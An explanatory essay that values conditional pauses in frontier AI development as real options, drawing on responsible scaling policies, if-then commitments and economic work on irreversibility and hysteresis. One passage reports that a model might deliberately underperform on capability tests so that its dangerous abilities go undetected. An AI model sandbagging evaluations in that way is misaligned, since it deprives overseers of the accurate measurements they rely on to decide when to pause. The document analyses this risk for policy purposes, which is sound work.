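# Valuing conditional future pauses in AI development as real options

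## Conditional pauses and the options they resemble

A conditional pause is a stop or slowdown in AI development that begins only if a stated condition is met. For example, a developer might promise to stop training stronger models if tests show that its newest one could guide an amateur through building a biological weapon, and to resume once it has safeguards against such use. Companies began publishing such promises in 2023, and advocates hoped governments would later turn them into law.

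Economists call the right to act later, once one knows more, a real option. Unlike the options traders buy on shares, it lets the holder do something in the world, such as close a mine or leave a flat. One can estimate the value of this right, and that value can fall while the holder waits. Both facts bear on whether promising to pause AI development later is a sensible alternative to pausing now or a way to avoid ever pausing.

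### Terms from AI development

The promises concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) uses the British government's definition: models that can do many kinds of work and are at least as capable as the best existing ones. The same paper traces much of the risk to a few large decisions, such as whether to start a final big training run and whether to release the result, and a pause would take effect at those points.

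Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, but compute is only a rough measure of capability because training methods improve. Anthropic's first safety policy (2023) therefore used "effective compute", which is roughly the compute a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. A developer that finds a method twice as efficient doubles its effective compute with the same chips.

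A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a particular thing, usually something dangerous. The ideal test for weapons advice would be impossible to run. Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, imagines giving one group of novices basic equipment and the model, giving a second group only the equipment, and counting how many in each make and release the weapon. Evaluators instead use substitutes, which range from laboratory work with a harmless stand-in to question-and-answer tests. Most tests in use in 2024 were the simpler kind, which set an easier task than helping someone make a real weapon. A model that does badly on them is therefore probably no use as a weapons adviser, but a good score doesn't show that a model would be useful. Even a poor score can mislead, since the same model may do better with other prompts, further training or more tools.

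Developers also use AI to build the next AI. *My picture of the present in AI* explains that this help translates only partly into faster progress, because engineering is one part of the labour, labour needs compute for experiments before it yields better algorithms, and better algorithms are one source of progress alongside larger training runs and more data. Even so, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. Faster progress leaves less time between a warning sign and the danger, which weakens any plan that relies on stopping at the warning.

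### Four policies

Someone worried about frontier AI can ask for a pause now. In March 2023, about 30,000 people signed a letter calling on laboratories to pause the training of AI systems, according to *Debate series* (West, 2023), which opened a debate about pausing on the Effective Altruism Forum. *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023) describes a thorough pause that would cover work on more capable general models, the algorithms used in that work, and production of the chips most useful for large training runs. Karnofsky would have supported such a pause if the whole world shared his view of the risks. Since it did not, he worried about a partial pause. Researchers might move to countries without one, or a ban on large training runs might let chips and methods accumulate, so that progress would jump when the ban ended.

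A conditional pause lets development continue for now but sets in advance an observable condition, called the trigger, that is supposed to stop it.

A company or government can also keep the ability to pause without promising to use it. A company can do this by holding enough cash to survive a period without new products, and a government by acquiring the legal powers and staff to order a halt. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) asked governments to build such capacity immediately, so that they could halt development "in response to worrying capabilities". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI both infeasible and undesirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that people can build AI safely. This statement reserves Anthropic's right to stop but does not set a trigger, because outsiders cannot observe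 a change of belief.

The remaining policy is never to pause. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose (2023) argued that a global pause that achieves its advocates' goals is unlikely, and that the machinery needed to enforce a global pause would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. The second objection also applies to a promise of a global pause, because somebody would have to keep the enforcement machinery ready. It is much weaker against a company's promise about its own models.

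Pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without a full stop, does not fit neatly into any of the four. Under Amodei's proposal, companies keep training models but take adequate time to align them (make them behave as intended) and add safeguards, and outside evaluators check that they have done so. Other major developers backed the call, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Before the idea was called pacing, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023) suggested that governments might limit how fast the effective training compute of frontier models grows. Like an immediate pause, pacing starts now, but it is less restrictive and leaves a full stop available for later.

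A waiting period is a set delay between two steps, such as the end of training and release. One that applies to every model regardless of test results amounts to a small, recurring unconditional pause, while one whose length depends on those results is a conditional pause. In its first policy, Anthropic left room for the conditional kind by pledging to plan its finances so that it could afford "an extended delay between training and deployment".

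### Where the conditional form came from

The idea became public in the autumn of 2023. Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September, and a week later METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a general description of such policies. METR had been advising companies on them. According to its description, a responsible scaling policy specifies which dangerous abilities a developer can handle with its present protections, how it will test for abilities beyond those, and what it will do if the tests find them. If they do and the developer cannot improve its protections quickly, it pauses.

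Anthropic based its version on "AI safety levels", loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level pairs a set of abilities with the safeguards they require, and the company committed to pause whenever its ability to scale up models outran its ability to provide those safeguards. If a model in training reached the warning level for the next tier, training would continue only if the safeguards were ready. Otherwise, Anthropic would stop and investigate whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, the company would write better tests before resuming. If the alarm was real, training would not resume until the company had defined the next level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed into the next tier, Anthropic would lock down access to it at once and consider deleting it.

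Between those two documents, on 25 September, someone writing as AnonResearcherMajorAILab posted "Aim for conditional pauses", one of the essays collected in *AI Pause Debate (2023)*. The post proposed regulation under which standard tests would trigger a compulsory pause, lasting until the developer showed that the risk would not arise. Among its reasons for waiting were that safety researchers would have stronger models to study by the time the pause came, that clearer evidence of danger would strengthen the will to stop, and that nobody would have to give up anything they were already doing. The author took seriously the objections that progress might speed up when the pause ended and that less cautious rivals might use the time to catch up.

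The name "if-then commitment" soon followed. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* used it for specific safety measures that companies would take on finding specific dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea, made it the title of his September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. (He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.) His worked example shows how much a usable commitment has to specify. The "if" is a model whose advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. That person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. The "then" is that the developer may release the model only where a determined user would reliably fail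 to extract the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that can't meet both conditions should not even keep such a model, so in practice it would have to pause as the warning signs appeared. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) then proposed six capabilities that might deserve this treatment.

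OpenAI and Google DeepMind had by then published their own frameworks, which differed in strictness. OpenAI ruled out further development of any model whose risk stayed "critical" after safeguards. Google DeepMind said it would either put development on hold or "implement additional protocols". At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set risk thresholds and, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The list later grew to twenty companies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them had not published the framework they promised.

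The originators mainly expected a conditional pause to impose little burden if the danger never appeared, which was also supposed to make agreement possible. Someone who expects dangerous models next year could sign expecting the commitment to bind soon, while someone who thinks the danger is decades off, or imaginary, could sign expecting to pay only for some testing. They wouldn't first have to settle who is right, and Karnofsky thought this could win conditional pausing a much broader consensus than an immediate pause. METR made the same argument, with the important condition that the evaluations be accurate enough.

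Some advocates expected large benefits. Christiano thought that very good policies, effectively implemented, might cut the risk tenfold. When a reader objected that a pause of a few years was unlikely to achieve that much, he replied that he was assuming international regulation, and that a pause would last much longer if the safety problems proved very hard. His estimate therefore applies to a pause that governments enforce, not to a company's promise alone.

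*Taking control* (2023) objected that the voluntary form presumes frontier AI safe until proven otherwise, lets each company decide how much risk is worth running, and allows the company to break its policy if it is worried about competitors. The last objection was accurate. METR had recommended such an escape clause for a developer that has exhausted other ways of limiting its rivals and says openly that its own scaling is no longer safe. Anthropic's clause was narrower, covering an extreme emergency such as reckless scaling by a rogue state. Karnofsky himself did not expect voluntary commitments to keep companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities in the long run, and he wanted regulation to take over.

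### The parts of an option

Suppose a woman signs a three-year lease on a flat at £1,000 a month, with no right to sublet. Within the year, her employer will decide whether to move her to another city. For £1,000 up front, the landlord will add a break clause that lets her leave for a £4,000 fee, but only on the first anniversary. If she is transferred, she will owe £24,000 for the remaining two years without the clause, or £4,000 with it. The clause saves her £20,000 if she is transferred and nothing if she isn't, so it is worth buying if she thinks the chance of a transfer is above one in twenty.

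The clause is worth buying only if the tenant is unsure whether she will stay. If she were sure of staying, she would not pay for it, and if she were sure of leaving, she would look for a one-year lease. She also has to learn her employer's decision in time to use the clause. If the decision comes in month thirteen, she has wasted the £1,000.

| Part of the option | In the lease | In a conditional pause |
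|---|---|---|
| The right | To leave early | To stop or slow development once the trigger is met |
| Its price | £1,000 for the clause | Testing, monitoring and financial reserves, paid for in advance |
| The cost of using it | The £4,000 fee | Lost revenue, delayed benefits, a smaller lead over rivals |
| Its expiry | The first anniversary | The point after which stopping no longer prevents the harm |
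| The uncertainty that gives it worth | Whether the transfer comes | Whether dangerous capabilities appear before adequate safeguards |

The comparison in the first row is imperfect, because an option is a right without an obligation, whereas a conditional pause is a promise. A developer that could not break its promise would have no choice once the trigger was met, while one that could rewrite its policy at will would keep its option but promise very little. The policies of 2023 fell between these extremes. Anthropic, for example, could amend its policy only with its board's approval and after consulting a separate trust, and it had to publish changes before they took effect. A developer might accept such limits because it expects pressure from rivals and investors when it later decides whether to pause, and does not entirely trust itself to decide well.

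Expiry is harder still, because the lease names a date and nobody knows the date for AI. Once someone has stolen a model's weights, or a rival has built its equal, a pause by the original developer may achieve little. Anthropic responded with a safety margin, setting its tests to give warning at a level of ability below the one it feared. It aimed for a gap equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute and tested after every fourfold increase. A model just below the warning level at one test could then undergo a fourfold increase before the next and still fall short of the feared level. This works only if the tests measure ability properly and the company has judged the gap correctly, and in 2023 Anthropic described the design of such tests as a nascent area of research.

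Whether a conditional pause is worth having therefore depends on three questions that the wording of the promise cannot settle. The first is when the benefit of waiting for more evidence outweighs the risk of what may go wrong in the meantime. The second is what weakens the right to pause between the day a developer makes the promise and the day it has to act. The third is how often those who made such promises kept them when the stated condition came true.

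## What waiting for information is worth

Suppose a developer can train a stronger model now, or wait one period for the result of a safety test and then decide. If the model is safe, training it yields a benefit of 100. If it is dangerous, training it causes an irreversible loss of 400. The developer thinks there is a 15 percent chance that the model is dangerous. Waiting reduces the benefit by 10 because the model arrives later. These numbers are illustrative and could be in any unit that measures both gains and losses.

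| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Never train | 0 |
| Train now | 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 400 = 25 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then train | 0.85 × 90 − 0.15 × 400 = 16.5 |
| Wait for a perfect test, train only if safe | 0.85 × 90 = 76.5 |

A developer that thought it had to make a final choice today would train, because 25 is better than nothing. If it can wait for a perfect test, it should, because waiting gains it 51.5. Waiting without learning anything would leave it 8.5 worse off than training now, because it would face the same gamble for a smaller prize. Information adds 60 to the value of waiting, several times the 8.5 lost to delay.

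The 60 is the expected loss that the test prevents, 0.15 × 400. More generally, if *p* is the chance of danger, *L* the loss and *c* the cost of delay, then with a perfect test, waiting beats training now whenever *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*. The cost of delay is multiplied by (1 − *p*) because the developer bears it only if the model turns out to be safe and worth having.

### Quasi-option value

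Economists call the 60 a quasi-option value. The idea goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), which considers a planner who can develop a wild valley today or leave it alone and decide later. Development is permanent, and by the later date the planner may know much more about what the untouched valley is worth. An analysis that replaces every uncertain amount with its average ignores the value of waiting for that information, and so makes development look better than it is. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) reached the same conclusion about a proposed ring road through the public forests around Paris. Even a planner who is indifferent to risk should correct for this bias.

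Quasi-option value can never be negative, as Fisher and Hanemann (1989) prove for the two-period case in *Option Value*. Someone who will learn the truth can pick the best action for each possible truth, and can always ignore the news and do what they would have done anyway. The paper also gives a partly hypothetical example about a wild relative of corn in the Mexican mountains that might help breeders produce a perennial crop. The expected future benefits were about $3.1 billion for developing the land and less than $0.8 billion for preserving it. Even so, the chance to learn whether the plant was useful was worth $0.328 billion, and development made sense only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount.

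A positive quasi-option value doesn't prove that one should wait. Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) corrected an economist who had confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. Arrow and Fisher had also said that an irreversible action may still be the right one.

The test is also worth less than 60 to the developer. That figure compares informed waiting with uninformed waiting, which the developer would never choose. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) distinguished quasi-option value from the ordinary value of information, which compares the informed decision with the best uninformed one. In the training example, the best uninformed decision is to train now and get 25, so the developer should pay at most 51.5 for access to the test.

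Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, whose 1994 book brought real options to a wide audience, would call the same 51.5 the option value. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes their measure from the older quasi-option value, which is the value of learning, given that one waits. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the net value of waiting, given that one will learn, and it is zero when acting at once is better.

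*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013), the working paper behind that article, shows how to get from one to the other. It defines a "simple option value", the worth of being able to act later even if one learns nothing. In the training example this is 16.5. Going ahead now makes sense only if the project is worth more today than these two option values added together. Here it is worth 25 today, while the simple option value of 16.5 and the quasi-option value of 60 add up to 76.5, so one should wait.

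One of Traeger's examples shows how the two measures can conflict. A project costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal chances, so it is worth 1 today. If delaying it by one period reduces its value by 40 percent, the quasi-option value is 0.3, but waiting is worth only 0.9 in total, so investing at once is better. An advocate of conditional pauses therefore needs to show that the value of the information exceeds the loss from delay, not only that it is positive.

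### When the test makes mistakes

No real test is perfect. Suppose the test catches 80 percent of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 20 percent of safe ones. The developer trains if the test raises no alarm and stops if it does. It trains a safe model with probability 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, and a dangerous one with probability 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03. Waiting is worth 0.68 × 90 − 0.03 × 400 = 49.2, which is well below the 76.5 for a perfect test but nearly twice the value of training now. A result with no alarm lowers the chance of danger from 15 percent to about 4 percent, and an alarm raises it to about 41 percent.

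If the false-alarm rate stays at 20 percent, waiting is better than training now only if the test catches at least about 40 percent of dangers. Below that, the test still provides some information, but not enough to justify the delay. Below about 25 percent, a developer that had already waited would do better to ignore the alarms.

In practice, the simpler weapons tests are more prone to false alarms than to missed dangers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which proposes a treaty built around a conditional pause, treats this as a basic difficulty for policy, because a model's high score may not persuade anyone that a pause is justified. In the example, such a test is still worth having. If it caught 95 percent of dangers but raised false alarms for half of all safe models, waiting would be worth 35.25, which is more than 25.

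Missed dangers are harder to deal with if the model can cause the test to miss them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that if a model can deliberately underperform on tests, every statement about its abilities carries an error that nobody can measure. A developer might believe that its test catches 80 percent of dangers when it catches 30. The developer would then expect waiting to be worth 49.2 but get 19.2, which is less than if it had trained at once. The safety case discussed in that paper avoids the problem by relying on controls that work whatever the model's abilities are. A conditional pause can't do this if its trigger is a capability test.

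### Four conditions

Waiting has positive value only if there is uncertainty, an irreversible step, information that arrives in time, and freedom to act on it.

A developer that already knew whether the model was safe would learn nothing from the test. If it knew that the model was safe, training now would yield 100 and waiting would yield 90. If it knew that the model was dangerous, it would not train, with or without the test.

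If the danger is uncertain but the harm is reversible, the developer could train today, discover the danger next period and undo the damage for free. Training now would be worth 85, because the loss never materialises, and waiting would be worth 76.5. Waiting can still be the better choice when the harm is not certain to be permanent. Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, showed that even a possibility of irreversibility can change how large an initial investment should be. In the all-or-nothing training decision, that possibility has to be large enough to outweigh the value lost through delay. If the harm may be impossible to reverse, but is otherwise reversible for free, waiting for a perfect test is better once the chance of irreversibility exceeds about one in seven.

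The OECD, the economic organisation of mostly rich countries, lists the opportunity to learn as a third requirement alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. If nothing will be learned, waiting is worth 16.5 and the developer should not wait. Slow learning also makes waiting less valuable. If every further period took another 10 off the benefit, a perfect test would be worth waiting seven periods for, but not eight. If the knowledge comes from using AI rather than from studying it beforehand, delay can postpone the learning too. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) takes this as a reason to adopt AI faster.

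The training example also assumes that nothing goes wrong during the wait. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) drops this assumption in a model of paced AI development. Each extra month of research exposes the world to some risk of catastrophe, but the knowledge gained lowers later risk. A short pause is worthwhile if that knowledge reduces risk by more than the wait adds. With the values chosen in one worked case, a twelve-month pause at the start cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 40 percent. The result depends heavily on how productive safety research is, and people disagree about that.

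Freedom to act is easy to overlook because a test looks useful even if nobody intends to act on its result. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends identifying the decision a test will inform before designing the test. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists ways testing can fail, including when other priorities override accurate results. A developer that will train regardless of the result gets 16.5 from waiting, which is 8.5 less than from training now, and its test protects nobody. With the test that catches 80 percent of dangers, waiting beats training now only if the developer has more than about a 26 percent chance of following the result. That threshold is low, but a company that has already spent heavily on the next model may not meet it.

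### If nobody knows the probability

The 15 percent is made up. Nobody has a record of past superhuman AI systems from which to calculate how often they turn out to be dangerous, and people who have thought hard about the question give very different answers. The table shows how much the choice of number matters, keeping everything else in the example fixed and assuming that the developer makes the best use it can of each test.

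| Chance of danger | Train now | Wait for perfect test | Wait for imperfect test | Best choice with imperfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 89.1 | 85.1 | Train now |
| 5% | 75 | 85.5 | 65.5 | Train now |
| 15% | 25 | 76.5 | 49.2 | Wait |
| 30% | −50 | 63 | 26.4 | Wait |
| 50% | −150 | 45 | 0 | Don't train |

With the imperfect test, waiting is best for any chance of danger between about 8 and 47 percent. Someone who says 10 percent and someone who says 40 percent disagree about whether training now is a good idea at all, but both should wait. With a perfect test the range is wider, starting at about 2.4 percent. So the decision requires a much less precise estimate than the objection suggests. A developer that trains now without naming a probability is still acting as if the chance were below about 8 percent.

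But a person who thinks the danger is one in a thousand falls outside the range and has no reason to wait in this example. If a person can only place the danger somewhere between 1 and 60 percent, the example doesn't settle whether they should wait.

The size of the loss is just as uncertain as its probability. If the loss is 4,000 instead of 400, waiting for the imperfect test is best only when the chance of danger is between about 1 and 8 percent. At 15 percent, the developer should not train even if the test finds no danger, because the remaining 4 percent chance of danger carries an expected loss of about 169, against an expected benefit of about 86. For someone who believes the worst outcomes are that bad, a conditional pause with a mediocre trigger is therefore too permissive, and the sensible policy is to stop now and resume only when a much better test exists.

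### When more learning means less caution

So far the developer could only train or not train. Many real choices are a matter of degree, such as how much larger to make the next model or how quickly to expand a data centre, and the case for caution is less clear for these.

Epstein's *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) compares two people who face the same uncertainty today but expect to learn different amounts before their next decision. If today's choice is all or nothing, the prospect of learning more never makes anyone more willing to take the irreversible step, as Arrow and Fisher would expect. The same holds for a planner deciding how much farmland to pave over, as long as today's paving affects the future only by limiting the planner's later options.

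It does not hold for a person deciding how much to save. In Epstein's example, someone divides their wealth between spending in three periods, and the return on their later investments is uncertain. Spending is the irreversible step because the money can't be recovered. If they expect good information about returns before they next invest, they have a reason to save more now to take advantage of it. But they also have a reason to save less, because better-informed investing will leave them better off later. Which reason is stronger depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly someone dislikes gambling with a given share of their wealth. Expecting better information leads them to save more if this measure is below 1 and to spend more now if it is above 1.

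A developer could reason in the same way. If it expects excellent tests next year, it might scale up more cautiously now to keep its choices open, or more boldly because it trusts the tests as a guide to when to stop.

In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found a similar split for a product that may turn out to be toxic as it accumulates. In their simplest cases, better future science justifies using less of the product today only if relative risk aversion is below 1. They note that published estimates of relative risk aversion run from 0.1 to 100. In a simulation with a value of 0.5, better information cut today's use from 10 units to 4, and to less than 2 when nobody could remove the substance once released. With a value of 2, better information increased today's use when the substance could be removed.

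Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the preference for flexibility holds widely even for choices of degree. They note that Epstein's mathematical condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a case that fails it may still favour caution. They also redefine the effect by how close today's choice is to the most flexible one. Under that definition, one of Epstein's apparent exceptions, a firm deciding how much equipment to buy, is no longer an exception. They consider the remaining exceptions special and probably unimportant in practice. A later version, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, concedes that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift benefits from one period to another. In Epstein's savings problem, that unwillingness goes together with high risk aversion, so the later version agrees with Epstein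 on that exception.

*Option Value and Flexibility* (Salanié and Treich, 2009) shows, however, that for most ways of describing a decision-maker's preferences, more information can push today's choice in either direction. Even the classic result depends on the action being impossible to reverse. In the paper's version of Arrow and Fisher's forest, correcting a mistake becomes gradually more expensive instead of impossible, and whether better information should mean less cutting today depends on the exact shape of those costs. Publishing a model's weights is close to irreversible because nobody can recall the copies, while making the next training run a tenth larger is usually closer to the gradual case.

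## A pause as an option to suspend and restart

The developer in the training example had not begun, so it could wait by doing nothing. Most conditional pauses would apply to companies that already have models in training, staff to pay and customers for earlier models. Such a company can only suspend its work and perhaps resume it later. Economists worked out how to value the right to suspend and resume work by studying mines.

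Brennan and Schwartz (1985), in *Evaluating Natural Resource Investments*, valued a hypothetical mine that could produce ten million pounds of copper a year for 15 years. Its owner can run the mine, close it temporarily or abandon it permanently. Pindyck (1990) explains in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that a closed mine still costs money because the owner must keep it from flooding or caving in, and that reopening it takes another large payment. Abandoning the mine ends the upkeep, but the owner may then have to restore the land. The copper price moves unpredictably, and at each price the owner chooses the state worth the most, including the value of any chance to switch again later.

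A paused AI developer would resemble the owner of a temporarily closed mine. It would still have to pay for idle chips and for researchers it hoped to keep, and guard the weights of half-trained models. Abandonment would mean deleting the weights and letting the team disperse. A conditional pause is meant to be temporary, so its cost includes the cost of restarting.

### Why a running programme keeps running

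In 1989 Avinash Dixit published a simpler model, which Pindyck summarises. A firm pays once to enter a market and once to leave it, and pays a running cost in between. If it knew future prices, it would enter when revenue covered the running cost plus interest on the entry payment. It would leave when revenue fell short of the running cost by more than the interest on the exit payment. Uncertainty raises the revenue at which the firm enters and lowers the revenue at which it leaves, because a firm that waits may learn that it needn't pay to switch.

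Suppose an AI programme costs 100 a year to run, 200 to start or restart, and 100 to stop. The interest rate is 4 percent. Yearly revenue has no trend and a volatility of 20 percent, so it changes by less than a fifth in about two years out of three. Dixit's model gives the following points for these illustrative numbers and some variations.

| Case | Start when revenue reaches | Stop when revenue falls to |
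|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 108 | 96 |
| 20 percent volatility | 166 | 65 |
| 20 percent volatility, free restart | 137 | 72 |
| 20 percent volatility, restart costs 10, free stop | 116 | 87 |

With the original costs and 20 percent volatility, a running programme keeps running and an idle one stays idle at any revenue between 65 and 166. At 80, an operator wouldn't start the programme, but one already running it would accept a loss of 20 a year, because stopping would cost 100 immediately and restarting would cost another 200 if revenue recovered. Economists call this hysteresis, when an activity continues after the conditions that justified starting it have gone, because stopping and restarting are costly. Even when stopping is free and restarting costs only about five weeks' running expenses, the same effect occurs between 87 and 116.

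Evidence of danger can enter this calculation as a fall in revenue, because the danger exposes the developer to lawsuits, lost customers and harm to its own people. If the evidence is equivalent to a fall from 170 to 120, a developer that has not begun will stay out, while one already running will continue. A pause trigger set at the point where nobody would begin therefore looks reasonable to a company that is still planning, but much too strict to the same company two years later. The stopping costs it has since taken on can explain this change, even if the company has not become reckless or dishonest.

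Anyone who wants a developer to use its right to pause should therefore want restarting to be cheap. In the example, a free restart raises the stopping point from 65 to 72. Agreeing in advance on what evidence would end the pause might help in the same way, because the developer would not have to negotiate the restart.

Mine owners have behaved much as the models predict. Many copper mines built in the 1970s, when prices were high, stayed open in the mid-1980s, even though Pindyck notes that real copper prices were then at their lowest since the Great Depression. *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992) describes the same pattern among firms in general, which can absorb operating losses for long periods before they leave the market.

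Moel and Tufano (1999), in *When are real options exercised?*, followed 285 North American gold mines from 1988 to 1997 and found strong evidence of hysteresis. At least 213 of the mines closed at some point, and only 26 of those reopened. Many of the others had run out of ore or closed for reasons unrelated to the gold price, and a large number closed in 1997, too late for any reopening to appear in the data. But even the 86 closings that owners blamed on low prices led to only ten reopenings. Employees and investors who hear that a pause is temporary have some reason to doubt it. The study also found that a company's decision to shut a mine depended on how profitable its other mines and businesses were, which the option model leaves out. Two AI developers with the same test results might likewise decide differently if only one has other income.

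Firms may abandon research projects more readily than mines. In *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, Weeds (1999) modelled a firm whose research project has unpredictable outcomes and found that it may abandon the project quickly as profitability declines, sometimes while it still expects a profit. AI development is partly research, so the mining example may overstate a developer's reluctance to stop. But Weeds's firm stops because profitability is declining. A dangerous AI capability can also be highly profitable, in which case the developer would not have that reason to stop.

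### The investment threshold

The best-known rule in this literature covers a single irreversible step. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986), a firm can pay a cost *I*, once, for a project worth *V*. The cost is a sunk cost, meaning that the firm can't recover it whatever it decides next. *V* moves at random, and the firm can wait as long as it likes. In the notation that Pindyck uses, the firm should pay only when *V* reaches

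*V\** = *I* × *β* / (*β* − 1),

where

*β* = ½ − (*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² + √([(*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² − ½]² + 2*r*/*σ*²).

Here *r* is the interest rate and *σ* is the volatility of the project's value. The payout rate, *δ*, is the income the firm gives up each year by not yet owning the project, as a share of *V*.

If interest and payout rates are both 4 percent, the terms in *r* − *δ* disappear and *β* is ½ + √(¼ + 0.08/*σ*²). At 20 percent volatility, the square root is 1.5, so *β* is 2 and the project must be worth twice its cost before the firm should invest. At 40 percent volatility, *β* is about 1.37 and the project must be worth about 3.7 times its cost.

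At 20 percent volatility, the right to decide later is worth a quarter of *I* when the project would just break even. When *V* reaches twice *I*, the right is worth the same as the profit from investing at once, so the firm no longer gains by waiting. The firm gives up more by waiting when the payout rate is higher, so at 8 percent, with the other numbers unchanged, the investment threshold falls from 2 to about 1.4 times *I*.

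McDonald and Siegel apply the same analysis to scrapping a project. With 20 percent volatility and both rates at 4 percent, an owner who could always scrap the project for 100 should keep it until its value falls to 50. With 40 percent volatility, the owner should wait until it falls to about 27. Greater uncertainty thus makes a firm slower to start a project and slower to give one up. Under this rule, uncertainty about AI does not by itself support a pause, because a company already running a programme can cite the same uncertainty as a reason to continue.

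### Where AI departs from the model

A copper mine's value depends on the price of copper, which is traded every day. An analyst can therefore build a portfolio of traded assets that rises and falls with the mine's value, and use market prices to value the owner's options. But no traded asset rises and falls with the harm that an AI pause would avert. Shares in AI companies reflect expected profits, so they might fall on news of a pause even if it would save many lives.

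Without such an asset, one can still calculate a threshold, but Pindyck points out that no theory then determines the correct discount rate, the rate used to mark down future gains. For a project with 20 percent volatility and no expected growth, the threshold is about 3.7 times the cost at a discount rate of 1 percent, 2 times at 4 percent and 1.6 times at 8 percent. A threshold for an AI pause might look precise, but it would mostly reflect the chosen discount rate.

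The firm in the option model also knows its project's current value and is uncertain only about the future, whereas an AI developer doesn't know how dangerous its system is today. The developer has test scores, with the errors already described, and no long price record from which to estimate volatility.

Moreover, *V* usually moves in small steps, so the firm can watch it approach the threshold. AI capabilities may change more suddenly. McDonald and Siegel's 1982 working paper considers one kind of sudden change, in which the project's value drops to zero and the opportunity disappears. The chance of such a drop has the same effect as a higher discount rate. If the right to invest has a 10 percent chance of vanishing each year, the threshold in the example with 20 percent volatility and 4 percent rates falls from 2 to about 1.5.

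This applies to a pause if the pause is treated as the investment, the harm it averts as *V*, and its unrecoverable cost as *I*. Most of that benefit could disappear at any time if someone stole the weights or a rival built an equally capable model. The developer should therefore pause on weaker grounds than it would if the right to pause were sure to last. The calculation assumes that the chance of losing this right is unrelated to *V*. For AI, the two probably rise together, since a more capable model is both more dangerous and more attractive to steal. That makes waiting for a large *V* riskier than the figure of 1.5 would imply.

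The owner of a mine also bears most of the losses from running it at the wrong time. In the programme that starts at 166 and stops at 65, suppose each year of operation also causes an expected harm of 40 to people outside the company. Someone who counted that harm would start only at about 219 and stop at about 96. Hysteresis can be reasonable because stopping and restarting have real costs, but between 96 and 65 the company continues only because the harm falls on other people and is left out of its accounts.

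### Whether a conditional pause is a real option at all

Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, objected to the habit of calling any staged project a real option. The right to abandon a project limits losses only if somebody will actually abandon it. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a model of how businesses adopt AI, Tewari (2026) reduces this argument to three requirements: a credible right, a bounded downside and a meaningful decision later.

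A developer has the right to stop training its own models. Whether outsiders should believe that it will do so depends partly on who makes the decision. Adner and Levinthal distinguish executives who are "holding the option", because they oversee many projects and can drop one without much consequence, from managers who are "being the option", because their careers depend on the project in question. The chief executive of a company whose only business is frontier AI is in the managers' position, while a regulator who oversees many companies is closer to holding the option.

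The loss before exercise is harder to bound for a conditional pause than for a financial option. Someone who buys an option on a share can lose only what they paid for it. In Tewari's model, a business that runs a pilot can lose only the cost of the pilot, and it commits to full deployment only if the pilot and later AI progress make that worthwhile. A developer that keeps training until a trigger is met risks more than its testing budget, because the AI model might help an attacker before anyone has tested it properly, or a thief might copy it. The loss is bounded only if the trigger comes well before the dangerous capability and adequate protections are in place until then. Tewari's model leaves out strategic competition and harm to outsiders, so it can't be used to determine how far before that capability the trigger should come.

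There may never be a clear point at which to decide. When a project misses a target, its managers can say that it would succeed with more time, more money or a different market, and no result can prove them wrong. Adner and Levinthal call this the "impossibility of proving failure". Managers at one technology firm told them about a "death row" of projects that the firm had formally marked for termination but kept reprieving. An AI developer whose model sets off a warning will face the same temptation to continue. Its engineers can propose another safeguard, a narrower release or a better test, and each proposal may be sensible.

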